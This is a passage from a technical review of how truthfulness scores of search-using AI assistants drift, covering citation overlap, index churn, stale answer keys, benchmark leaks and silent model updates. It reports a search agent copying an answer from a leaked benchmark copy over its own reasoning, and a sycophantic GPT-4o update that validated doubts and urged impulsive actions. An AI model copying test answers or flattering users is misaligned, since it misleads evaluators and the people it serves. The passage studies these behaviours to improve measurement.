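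The two sets of figures are not fully comparable. The repeats leave out answers without any citation, which made up 57.8% of ChatGPT's runs. If the daily figures include such answers, each one counts as zero overlap whenever the neighbouring day's answer has citations. That would make the days look less alike than they are, so it can't explain why they match the repeats so closely. The brands named in the answers are a bigger problem, because they overlapped more between days (0.45 to 0.59) than between repeats within 24 hours (0.33 to 0.48). An extra day can hardly make answers more alike, so the two collections must differ in something other than time. The difference in overlap is about 0.1, which could mask a small amount of real daily drift.

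Sielinski, who works for the company IQRush, reports in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) that repeated answers to one query had a median overlap, counted by website, of about 0.30 on Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 on OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 on Perplexity. Each query has 36 pairs of answers, which is the number of ways to pair nine daily runs, so the two answers in a pair were between one and eight days apart. The figures therefore combine drift with run-to-run variation, as the daily ones do, and are not a baseline for run-to-run variation alone.

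| Study | Time between runs | System | What counts as a source | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Koudas | Same day | OpenAI model through the API | Page | 0.15 |
| Schulte and colleagues | Up to 24 hours | Four assistants | "Cited source" | 0.32–0.43 |
| Schulte and colleagues | One day | The same four | "Cited source" | 0.34–0.42 |
| Tannenbaum | One day | ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity | Page | 0.33 |
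| Sielinski | One to eight days | Gemini, SearchGPT, Perplexity | Website | 0.29–0.50 (medians) |
| Kirsten and colleagues | About two months | Google AI Overviews | Page | 0.18 |
| Kirsten and colleagues | About two months | Ordinary Google results | Page | 0.45 |

Across these studies, overlap does not fall steadily as the time between runs grows. The lowest value comes from two runs on the same day, by a model whose search queries overlapped by only 2.7%. Individual assistants don't have a typical value either. In Schulte and colleagues' test, Gemini was the most repeatable of the four assistants, with an overlap of 0.51 within 24 hours, while Perplexity reached only 0.28. Sielinski found roughly the reverse. The studies differed in their questions, unit of counting and means of access. A tester who wants to know whether sources have drifted therefore needs a baseline from the same questions,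 collected in the same way, rather than one from another study.

Sielinski checked directly whether the cited pages had changed, by computing a hash of each page's readable text at every daily run. Most pages of the leading websites stayed the same from day to day, although those websites' shares of citations rose and fell. A few websites showed a new hash every day, probably because of advertisements or time stamps. Edits to the pages therefore explain little of the change in citation shares over the nine days. In another series, with runs ten minutes apart, one website's share of SearchGPT's citations on running gear ranged from about 9.4% to 12.5% within four hours.

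These data also show signs of real drift. If the rankings varied only by chance, the ninth day would resemble the first as closely as the second day does. Sielinski measured how similarly two days ranked the most cited websites, on a scale where 1 means the same order. For Gemini's answers about bird feeders, consecutive days averaged 0.87, but the first and last days reached only 0.69. For its answers about running gear, the two values were 0.91 and 0.90. The bird feeder result depends on a single pair of days, and the first day was unusual because one website received 3.2% of the citations that day and almost none afterwards.

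A repeat test can also make an assistant look more stable than it is. Tannenbaum, whose company Aiso Boost monitors citations, collected sources on three consecutive days in June 2026 and found that the first two days' sets were identical. The service may have returned saved answers, or the collection software may have reused answers it had saved itself. Tannenbaum discarded that comparison. A tester who kept it would have reported no variation, although the overlap one day later was 0.33.

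### Drift over ten weeks

Over longer periods, the sources change more than chance would explain. Chen and Koudas collected answers to their 651 questions every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026 and divided the period into 14-day windows. Within each window, they counted how often the assistants cited each page. They then calculated how much of the difference in citation counts between pages of the same website was common to two windows. Each count covers two weeks and hundreds of questions, so much of the run-to-run variation averages out.

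| System | Shared after two weeks | Shared after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 14% |
| Gemini | 47% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 22% | 0% |

The baseline is the 63% to 67% of the variation that was repeatable within a single window. For ChatGPT, about four fifths of the repeatable part had disappeared after ten weeks. These percentages describe which pages an assistant favours across many answers. They are not Jaccard overlaps and don't show how many sources a single answer would keep. The figures for Perplexity are weaker than the others because 96% of its answers cited nothing. Gemini answered only some of the questions during the first month.

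A later test suggests that much of this change happened in retrieval. By 7 October, Chen and Koudas had sent the questions to the OpenAI model 13 more times and recorded which pages its search returned. How often a page came up in these searches explained 42% of the variation in citations from the last days of the collection, in September, but only 14% from its first two weeks, in June. The test can't attribute the change to the index alone, because search results also depend on the queries the model writes. A silent update to the model or the search tool could have contributed.

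Most of this research serves companies that want to know how often assistants mention their products, so the questions are about products. Shops and review sites replace their pages often, and a question about the best running shoe has many acceptable sources, whereas the page that gives the opening year of a bridge may stay in place for years. The turnover rates from this research therefore don't apply to a truthfulness test. None of the four studies of product questions marked the answers as true or false.

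### Enlarging an index while the model stays fixed

To find out how the index affects the answers, a researcher has to change only the index. Ning and Li (2026) did this in *Same Agent, Different Answers* with a seven-part index of FineWeb, a large public collection of web text. A fixed system searched only one part first, and then all seven.

The main test used 400 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into Google. The system used each question, word for word, as its search query, then passed up to 1,200 characters from each of the eight highest-ranked documents to the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model could combine these extracts with its own knowledge or reply "UNKNOWN". The model answered every question twice with the small index and twice with the large one. Ning and Li had saved the extracts beforehand, so both repeats with the same index used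 identical text, and any difference between them came from variation in the model.

A DeepSeek model then judged whether each pair of answers gave the same fact. It saw neither the answer key nor which index each answer came from. Let k(x, y) be 1 if answers x and y give the same fact and 0 if they don't. For one question, call the answers with the small index L₁ and L₂, and those with the large index H₁ and H₂. The agreement within an index is

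w = ½ [k(L₁, L₂) + k(H₁, H₂)]

and the agreement across the two indexes is

c = ¼ [k(L₁, H₁) + k(L₁, H₂) + k(L₂, H₁) + k(L₂, H₂)]

Excess answer churn, D, is the average of w − c over all questions. The same quantity can be written as a difference between two rates of disagreement:

D = (disagreement across the indexes) − (disagreement within an index)

If the system gives one fact twice with the small index and a different fact twice with the large one, w is 1, c is 0 and the question contributes 1. If all four answers agree, it contributes 0. If the answers vary, but in the same way with both indexes, it contributes 0 on average.

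Answers from different indexes disagreed in 21.125% of comparisons, while answers from the same index disagreed in 10.875%. The difference, or excess answer churn, is 10.25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.2 to 13.4. Someone who ran the test once before and once after the index was enlarged would have seen answers change on about a fifth of the questions and attributed every change to the enlargement, overestimating its effect by a factor of about two.

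Subtracting the within-index rate matters even more when the researcher compares wording instead of facts. After minor clean-up, the texts differed in 81.2% of comparisons across the indexes and in 74.75% within an index, a difference of 6.4 percentage points. More than nine tenths of the changes in wording would have occurred without any change to the index.

Excess answer churn is the rate at which two answers from the same index agree minus the rate at which two answers from different indexes agree. It can differ from the share of questions whose usual answer changed. Suppose the model answers 1894 in 80% of runs with the small index and in 20% with the large one, and otherwise answers 1896. Two answers from the same index agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two answers from different indexes agree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The question contributes 0.36 to excess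 churn, although its usual answer has reversed. In Ning and Li's experiment, the two measures happen to be close. On 40 of the 400 questions, both answers agreed within each index and no answer agreed across them. These questions account for 10 of the 10.25 points of excess churn.

The same formula works for sources if Jaccard overlap replaces k. Applied to the topic averages of Schulte and colleagues, it gives an excess between −0.03 and 0.01 from one day to the next, which is indistinguishable from zero.

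Most of the documents changed with the larger index. On average, only 1.19 of the eight documents were the same with both indexes (a Jaccard overlap of about 0.08), and no question kept all eight. Yet 79% of the answer pairs across the indexes still gave the same fact, compared with 89% within an index. Different documents often contain the same fact, and the model may be able to state it without any of them. A very low source overlap is therefore weak evidence that the answers have changed. Questions with clean reversals kept slightly fewer documents than the rest, but statistical tests of the difference were inconclusive.

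### Why the accuracy hardly moved

Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points when the index grew, from about 16.6% to 15.1%. Ning and Li compared each answer from the small index with one from the large index, which gives 800 comparisons. In 46 of them a match with the answer key disappeared, and in 34 a new match appeared. The score shows only the difference, 12 out of 800:

change in accuracy = share of gains − share of losses = 34/800 − 46/800 = −1.5 points

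Gains and losses cancel because a new document can help or harm. When the system searched one part of the index, it twice failed to say who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*. With all seven parts, it correctly named Polly Walker both times. Asked for the name of Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, it answered *Devastator* with one part, which matches the answer key, and *Executor*, a different ship, with all seven. Every document that enters the top eight pushes another one out, and either may hold the right answer. In the invented case from March and June, the drop from 400 to 380 correct answers could consist of 20 losses and no gains, or of 60 losses and 40 gains.

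In a further 155 of the 800 comparisons, the answer changed from one fact to another but neither matched the key, so the change did not affect accuracy. Some of these changes may have replaced one false answer with another, while others had nothing to do with truth. For example, a question about the first three horses in the Grand National did not name a year, and the system gave the 2013 result with the small index and the 2019 result with the large one.

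The strict grading also hides some changes. Ning and Li marked an answer correct only if its whole text matched a reference answer after minor clean-up. A full sentence containing the right name could therefore fail, which helps to explain the low accuracy. On 35 of the 40 questions with clean reversals, none of the four answers matched the key. A grader like SimpleQA's, which accepts a reference answer inside a longer reply, would probably have counted some of these as gains or losses. The small change in accuracy therefore can't show that the system was equally truthful with both indexes. The counts of gains and losses also include ordinary run-to-run variation, which only the churn figure removes.

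Ning and Li repeated the test with 200 quiz questions from the TriviaQA dataset, and with a larger DeepSeek model on 100 of the original questions.

| Test | Excess answer churn (95% interval) | Change in accuracy | Clean reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, V4 Flash | 10.25 points (7.2 to 13.4) | −1.5 points | 40 of 400 |
| TriviaQA, V4 Flash | 2.1 points (0.1 to 4.5) | +1.25 points | 5 of 200 |
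| Natural Questions, V4 Pro | 8.75 points (4.0 to 14.25) | +3.0 points | 6 of 100 |

The answers to TriviaQA changed much less, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. The model was already far more reliable on these questions. Repeats with the same index agreed in about 97% of cases, and the model matched the key 68% of the time even without any documents. An assistant that can answer correctly without searching has less need to rely on the search results. Accuracy rose slightly on TriviaQA and fell slightly on Natural Questions, so the direction of the change in accuracy does not indicate how many answers changed.

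The churn figures depend on a DeepSeek model's judgments of which answers give the same fact, and no person checked those judgments. An OpenAI model judged a sample of 50 questions again and agreed with DeepSeek on 95.7% of the pairs. On that sample, the excess churn was 9.5 points with the DeepSeek judge and 11 with the OpenAI judge, so the excess does not seem to come from the choice of judge.

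It is harder to say how the result applies to a public assistant. Ning and Li's system searched once per question and never rewrote the query. An assistant that searches several times may correct a bad first result or build on it, and the experiment does not show which happens more often. On both sets of questions, the model was more accurate without search (17.6% on Natural Questions, compared with 15.1% with the full index), which suggests that the retrieved text hurt its answers at least as often as it helped. A commercial search engine with better ranking could produce more or less churn.

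The experiment also enlarged one index in one fixed order, with no time passing. On the live web, publishers edit and delete pages as well as add them, and the engine changes its ranking. The 10.25 points are therefore not a monthly rate, and a different set of added pages could have given a different figure. The experiment does establish that changing the index can alter answers by more than chance while the model and its instructions stay the same.

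Ning and Li also tested an intermediate index with three of the seven parts. Churn was 7.9 points from one part to three and 6.3 points from three to seven. These add up to 14.2 points, more than the 10.25 measured directly between one part and seven. Some answers had changed and then changed back. With one part and with seven, the system answered that the last season of the series *Gotham* began in January 2019, but with three it answered that there would be no new season. Similarly, a tester who checks an assistant only in March and June would miss an answer that was different only in April and May.

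## Answer keys that go out of date and test questions that leak online

A test may stop measuring truthfulness within a few months, even if the questions, the answer key and the assistant all stay the same. If a fact has changed, a tester using the old key will mark the new, correct answer wrong. If someone has published the questions with their answers, an assistant with search can find the page and copy from it.

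### When the fact changes

Suppose a tester writes the question "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" in June 2024 and enters "Rishi Sunak" in the answer key. Keir Starmer took office on 5 July. If the key isn't updated, an assistant that correctly answers "Keir Starmer" in August is marked wrong, while one that relies on an old page and answers "Rishi Sunak" gets the point.

The tester can repair this by giving each entry the dates between which it holds. In August 2024 the key would read:

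| Answer | Valid from | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | 25 October 2022 | 5 July 2024 |
| Keir Starmer | 5 July 2024 | no end date yet |

The grader then uses the entry that was valid on the day of the run. A reply from 20 June must name Sunak, and one from 20 August must name Starmer. On the day of the handover, the tester can accept both names or leave the question out. Because the old entry stays in the key, the tester can also regrade saved replies from either month. If the question included the date ("Who was prime minister on 1 June 2024?"), its answer would never change, but the test would no longer show whether the assistant can find the current office-holder.

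Some tests already date their answers, but only by year. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes 254 questions for which a web search brings up conflicting or unhelpful pages. For each question, it records the year the answer last changed and the date of the next review. About a quarter of the answers typically change within a year, so someone has to keep checking them. A year may also be too coarse, because a grader can't tell from the year alone which of two prime ministers is the right answer for July 2024. *StaleBench* (2026), a test of the stored notes that AI agents search, has the same limit because it takes its "current" labels from the validity years in Wikidata, a public database of facts. In that test, a search program that compares texts rated old and new statements about the same office as about equally relevant, and it picked the old one 53% of the time.

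An answer key that lists both the current and the outdated answer lets the grader separate outdated replies from other errors. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) sorts replies into timely, superseded and unclear. Two doctoral students who independently labelled 200 replies agreed on only 76% of them, although an automatic grader later matched their final labels on 92.5%.

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how outdated five widely used question sets were by July 2025. They selected the questions whose answers can change, looked up the current answers online and compared them with the keys. One key, released in 2023, still gives China as the most populated country, but the current answer is India. The last two columns of the table convert their results into shares of the whole set.

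| Question set | Questions whose answer can change | Of these, outdated | Outdated, whole set | Current answers by GPT-4o-mini marked wrong, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% | 2.4% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% | 2.5% |

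An old key would therefore lower this model's score by between half a point and four and a half points. None of the eight models in the study could search. An assistant that can search should find the current answer more often, and so lose more points to an old key.

The figures are rough. A manual check of 105 of the looked-up answers found about one in ten wrong, so some of the "outdated" entries may still be correct. The Natural Questions row also looks too high. It implies that GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated entry, yet the model did so for only 37% of all the changeable questions. A language model judged which answers matched, and may have done so inconsistently.

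BoolQ comes with a short passage for each question, and these passages have aged too. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, gave answers that matched the current facts 2.7 points more often than they matched the key. With the passage, its answers matched the current facts 12.2 points less often than they matched the key. An old document and an old key tend to agree, so an answer that is no longer true can be marked correct.

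### When the documents move but the facts stay

Some answer keys list the pages that contain the answer rather than the answer itself. These keys go out of date sooner, because pages change much faster than most facts. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which the documents moved a great deal. They took 203 questions that programmers had asked about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, and broke the answers into 640 key facts. They collected the contents of ten software projects from October 2024 and again from October 2025. Between those dates, LangChain's own main collection shrank by 67%.

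The later collection still supported all but one of the 640 facts, and so 202 of the 203 questions. The supporting documents were less concentrated in LangChain's main collection, which supplied 51% of them in 2024 and 25% in 2025. For a question about an error in loading PDF files, the number of relevant documents rose from 12 to 26, and the largest share now came from LlamaIndex, a competing project.

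Kuissi and colleagues also compared how 14 search models ranked on the two collections, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Fourteen models make 91 pairs. When models were scored on how many of the relevant documents they found in their first 50 results, τ was 0.978, meaning that one pair changed places. It was 0.846 (seven pairs) for a measure that rewards varied, relevant results near the top, and 0.692 (about 14 pairs) for the share of key facts that the first 20 results covered. The ranking was steadier than some of the scores. For BM25, an older method that matches words, the share of key facts covered fell from 58% to 49%.

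The rankings held up because the team judged all the documents again in 2025. With the 2024 list of relevant files, a model that found the same fact in its new place would have received no credit. This is a reason to build the answer key for a truthfulness test from facts rather than a list of files. The result is weaker evidence about truth, however, because a language model decided whether each document supported a fact from the original answer, and nobody checked whether the advice in that answer still works.

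### When search finds the answer key

Search-time contamination occurs when an assistant's search returns material from the test itself, such as a page with a question and its answer. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) looked for it in SimpleQA, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, 2,500 difficult questions from experts in many fields). They ran three of Perplexity's search agents in May and June 2025 and logged every source each agent retrieved.

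A question counted as leaked if the search retrieved a web address on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, and that address contained the test's name.

| Test | Questions with a leaked source | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.4% | More than 10 points higher on leaked questions for one agent, 20 for another |
| SimpleQA | 1.0–1.2% | About 7 points higher for two agents (both 100%), 1.3 for the third |
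| GPQA | 1.9–4.2% | No gain |

To check whether leaked questions were easier than the rest, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15 points. In one earlier run, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of HLE, and gave the copied answer.

The leaks have little effect on overall scores. A drop of 15 points on 3.4% of the questions lowers an HLE score by about half a point. On SimpleQA, the leaks added at most 1.2 points, even if the agents would have got every leaked question wrong without them. But the method misses copies on blogs, in papers and on other websites. It can also produce false positives, because the HLE search looked for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete".

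Han and colleagues tried to exclude other copies of the test questions by limiting the search to pages from before each test's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, most visibly for the agent that searches most thoroughly. Some of the newer pages may have held leaked answers, while others may have been legitimate sources. The date filter also relied on information that many pages lack, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall was due to leaks.

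The leak rate can also change between runs of the same test. It rises as copies of the test spread and can fall suddenly when copies are removed. Han and colleagues asked for the removal of several copies of HLE and noted that this might make their own study harder to reproduce. The rate also depends on the search tool. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read its dataset previews. An update that let the tools read these previews could raise a score without making the assistant more truthful.

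The usual protections against leaks are weak. Test developers put a marker string in their files so that AI companies can leave them out of training data, but some people who copied HLE and GPQA removed it. Both tests required an access form, but people with access still uploaded open copies. Han and colleagues recommend using several filters at once, searching the logs for the text of the questions, and publishing the filters with the score. A closed document collection excludes pages containing copies of the test, as long as nobody has added them to it.

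Developers run into the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records small downward corrections to search-based scores after an improved check found solutions that the original had missed. Testing can also create new traces online. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays Anthropic's observation that some commercial websites turn search queries into public pages, which later runs may find.

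Publishing test questions also makes it harder to tell how much models have improved. On the 111 questions in the hardest part of SealQA, the best model that Pham and colleagues tested before releasing the questions scored 14.4% with search. GPT-5, which they tested afterwards, scored 43.2%. They list its training cutoff as September 2024, months before the release, but its search tool could have found the questions online. They say they can't rule this out, so some of the 29-point gain may come from copying.

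### Answers the model already knew

A model may also know the answer before it searches. BrowseComp is a test of 1,266 questions that usually take a lot of browsing to answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) put BrowseComp questions to six models with all tools removed and gave each model four attempts. Each model answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once.

Such answers make a search test look more repeatable than the search is. Let m be the share of questions that the model answers from memory, in the same way every time, whatever the search returns. Let r be the rate at which two runs agree on the rest. Then

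observed agreement = m + (1 − m) × r

If a model answers 40% of the questions from memory (m = 0.4) and its runs agree on 70% of the questions that depend on search (r = 0.7), the runs agree on 82% of all questions. The tester sees 18% disagreement, although the rate is 30% on the questions that depend on search. If a newer model knows more and m rises to 0.6, agreement rises to 88% even though search is as erratic as before. The low churn on TriviaQA in Ning and Li's experiment is probably an example of this effect.

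A tester can estimate the effect by running the questions several times without search, then reporting agreement separately for those the model never gets right. Accuracy without search will overstate m, because a bad search can displace a correct answer. In another experiment, *LiveBrowseComp* let models search a fixed collection with every document that supported the answer removed. The average share of questions solved at least once in four attempts fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2%. The test was harsh, since only irrelevant and misleading documents remained, but it shows that changes in the index can make a model miss questions it could answer without search.

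Answers from memory can be repeatable but false. A model that learned in 2023 that Rishi Sunak is prime minister may say so in every run in which it doesn't search. A grader using the key from June 2024 would mark that answer correct every time.

### Tests with new questions

One remedy for leaks and for answers from memory is to keep replacing the questions. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions, each depending on at least one fact published in the 90 days before its researchers built the test. They left out facts that might change within the 90 days and widely reported events, which models may pick up through later training. Every model scored below 2% without search.

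With search, the eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new test, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The researchers describe the drop as 25 to 40 points, but in their detailed results nine models fell by 27 to 36 points, DeepSeek V4 Pro by 23.1, and DeepSeek v3.2 by 13.8. The ranking also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 last on BrowseComp but sixth on the new test.

The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of answers from memory. They rule out harder questions as the cause because people using only web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took about as long. That is good evidence that the two sets are similarly difficult for people, but it doesn't show whether the assistants had remembered the BrowseComp answers or found leaked copies online. Either was possible because BrowseComp has been public since 2025, and brand-new questions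 remove both advantages.

*LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) generates questions automatically from recent news, with a new edition planned every quarter. Without search, models correctly answered 3.5% to 21.5% of its 200 human-checked questions. Seven of these models scored 55% to 74% without search on FreshQA, an older test that keeps its questions and updates the answers. Models can still guess some answers about recent events. When asked which US agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, many correctly said the CIA, apparently because it has a long history of covert operations abroad.

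Both tests avoid questions whose answers may change soon, which keeps the key valid while the edition is in use. Neither test would therefore include the question about the prime minister, but Zhang and colleagues are working on a separate extension for such questions.

### Comparing one edition with the next

Each edition is a different test, so a lower score on the next one may only mean that its questions are harder. For example, *LIVESEARCHBENCH* (2025) compares two dated copies of Wikidata and turns the facts that changed between them into questions. It used the same procedure to build two editions of 300 questions each, one from changes in late 2021 and the other from changes in mid-2025. Two small models, each run with seven methods, averaged 28.8% on the first edition and 12.2% on the second.

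The models were the same, so the gap of 16.6 points doesn't measure progress or decline. Part of the gap comes from memory, since the models had probably seen the 2021 facts in training. Memory may not explain all of it, because the gap was 9 to 14 points when the models answered directly and up to 27 points with some search methods.

To measure a trend, a tester needs something that stays the same across editions of the test, such as a set of repeated questions. The answers to these questions must stay valid, and the questions have had the most time to leak or enter a newer model's training data. Keeping them unpublished slows this, but the provider of a hosted assistant still receives every question.

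The other option is to run a reference system on both editions and subtract its change:

adjusted change = (change in the assistant's score) − (change in the reference's score)

Suppose an assistant scores 60% on the spring edition of a test and 54% on the summer edition, while an unchanged reference system falls from 50% to 45%. The assistant's adjusted change is −6 − (−5) = −1 point, so the new questions account for most of the drop. The reference system needs a fixed search tool as well as fixed weights, because the search tool also affects scores. On LIVENEWSBENCH, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with the search software that Zhang and colleagues wrote and 40% through Anthropic's own search interface.

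The subtraction works only if new questions affect both systems equally, and the results for BrowseComp and *LiveBrowseComp* show that they may not. GLM 5.1 scored 34.1 points lower on LiveBrowseComp, the newer test. The model was the same on both tests, so the adjusted change should be zero. With Seed 2.0 as the reference, which fell by 35.8 points, GLM 5.1 appears to improve by 1.7 points. With DeepSeek v3.2 as the reference, it appears to get worse by 20.3 points. Using several references would at least reveal such a disagreement. A fixed reference also becomes outdated, because each new edition of the test is further removed from the knowledge in its weights, while the assistant's provider may keep updating its model.

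## Unannounced changes to the deployed assistant

A truthfulness score can also change because the provider has altered the assistant. Some of these changes are deliberate, such as a new set of weights, while others are faults that even the provider takes weeks to find.

### What can change under one name

The table gives an invented example for each part that a provider can change.

| Part | Example | Possible effect on the score |
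|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training makes the model more agreeable | More wrong answers to questions that contain a false assumption |
| System prompt | A new line asks for shorter answers | Replies omit details that the answer key requires |
| Search component | The assistant reads five pages per search instead of ten | It misses facts that only lower-ranked pages contain |
| Filters | A stricter filter blocks questions about medicines | Correct answers become declined ones |
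| Routing | More questions go to a smaller model | More errors on facts the smaller model has not stored |
| Reasoning effort | The default drops from high to medium | Less checking before the answer |
| Numerical precision | The provider compresses the weights | Near-ties between tokens fall the other way, for better or worse |
| Trials | A tenth of the users receive a candidate version | The score depends on the tester's group |

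Some changes affect only part of the traffic. If a share s of the requests goes to a changed system with accuracy B, and the rest to the old system with accuracy A, the expected score is

S = (1 − s) × A + s × B

In Kale's test, GPT-5-mini scored 23 points lower than GPT-5 without search and 6 points lower with it. If a provider sent 10% of the questions to GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5, the score would fall by 2.3 points without search and 0.6 points with it. A test with search can therefore miss a change of model that a test without search would detect.

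The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of reaching the changed system. If a provider runs a trial by assigning each account to the old or new version, a tester with one account sees only that version, so s is either 0 or 1.

Routing and filters can also differ between services that offer the same model. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, note that OpenAI has announced a router that may move sensitive ChatGPT conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model. They found no indication that the router is active for GPT-4o queries through the API. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. A test may therefore count a question as declined on Azure even though GPT-5 answers it through OpenAI's API.

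### GPT-4o and deepseek-chat

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the older version back by the next day, while paying users still had to wait some hours. Two people who tested "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT on the morning of 29 April could therefore have tested different versions if only one of them paid.

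OpenAI's account describes the model's manner, not its factual accuracy. A sycophantic model would probably do worse if a user wrote "The bridge opened in 1896, didn't it?" when the right year is 1894, but a test that asks neutrally for the year might show no change. OpenAI's own checks did not prevent the release. A summary on a DeepLearning.AI forum, *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, says that offline evaluations and small user trials had given positive results, although expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

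This was one of several updates. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, notes that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would refine both its training methods and its system prompts. A tester who noticed a further change in May could not have told whether the training or the system prompt was responsible.

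The API name deepseek-chat has covered even more versions. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months, about one every two months. A tester who ran the same questions in March and June would usually have tested two different models. DeepSeek records these changes in its public release notes, so they are not strictly silent updates. A reader who knows the date of a test can look up the release, but a study that gives only the name "deepseek-chat" does not identify which version it tested.

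### Faults that the provider's own tests missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how three faults degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. The company says all three were accidents and that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

From 5 August, the first fault sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to traffic distribution on 29 August increased this share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. If these servers answered, say, ten percentage points fewer questions correctly, the average score would have dropped by 0.08 points at first and by 1.6 points in the peak hour. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-ups to a misrouted request were likely to go to the same server. One tester could therefore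 have lost almost the full ten points while another lost none. The share of misrouted requests also depended on the access route, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

The second fault, from 25 August to 2 September, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the text, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.

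The third fault came from numerical precision. Claude computed next-token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but some operations on one type of processor used 32-bit numbers. The operations could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper error in a routine that quickly finds the most probable tokens. The routine sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. In a truthfulness test, such a fault could remove the first token of a correct answer and leave the model to continue with a less likely one. The model might then answer the same question correctly on one request and incorrectly on the next, which a tester would easily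 mistake for ordinary run-to-run variation.

Anthropic found the faults hard to separate from such variation. Users began complaining in early August, but the company did not open an investigation until late that month. Its evaluations did not show the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault, the company announced on its status page *Model output quality* (2025) that it had identified the causes and put fixes in place.

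A similar delay occurred in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three changes in the product. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt to make answers less wordy. Anthropic found that this line, combined with other prompt changes, hurt the quality of the code, and removed it on 20 April. At first, neither the staff's use of the product nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems.

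None of the three changes affected the weights or the API. Someone monitoring Claude through the API during those six weeks would not have detected the worse results that users of the product were getting. Both of Anthropic's accounts concern general quality or programming, and neither reports a change in factual accuracy.

### The 2023 drift study and its critics

The best-known study of changes in a commercial model is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou released in July 2023. They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. Some results improved and others got worse. In the most quoted result, GPT-4's accuracy on questions about whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

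Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that every number in this test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that the number was prime, the June version nearly always answered that it was not, and neither reliably worked out the answer. If half of the numbers had not been prime, a model that always gave the same answer would have scored 50%, whichever answer it gave. The test of computer code had a similar weakness. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted the code as unusable because it did not run with the marks included. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study had found changes in behaviour but had not shown a loss of ability.

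The distinction matters less for a truthfulness test of a deployed assistant, because a false answer misinforms the user whether or not the model could have answered correctly. But the criticism of the questions still applies. If the right answer to most yes-or-no questions in a test is yes, an update that makes an assistant slightly more likely to answer yes will raise its score without making it better informed.

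Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two dated releases, so their study shows how much an alias can change when the provider points it at a newer version. It does not show that a pinned version changed. They also measured how often a single version's answers changed when they repeated a question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives these rates as 2.8% and 7.0%. The change in results on prime numbers between the releases was far larger.

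### One name in August and October 2025

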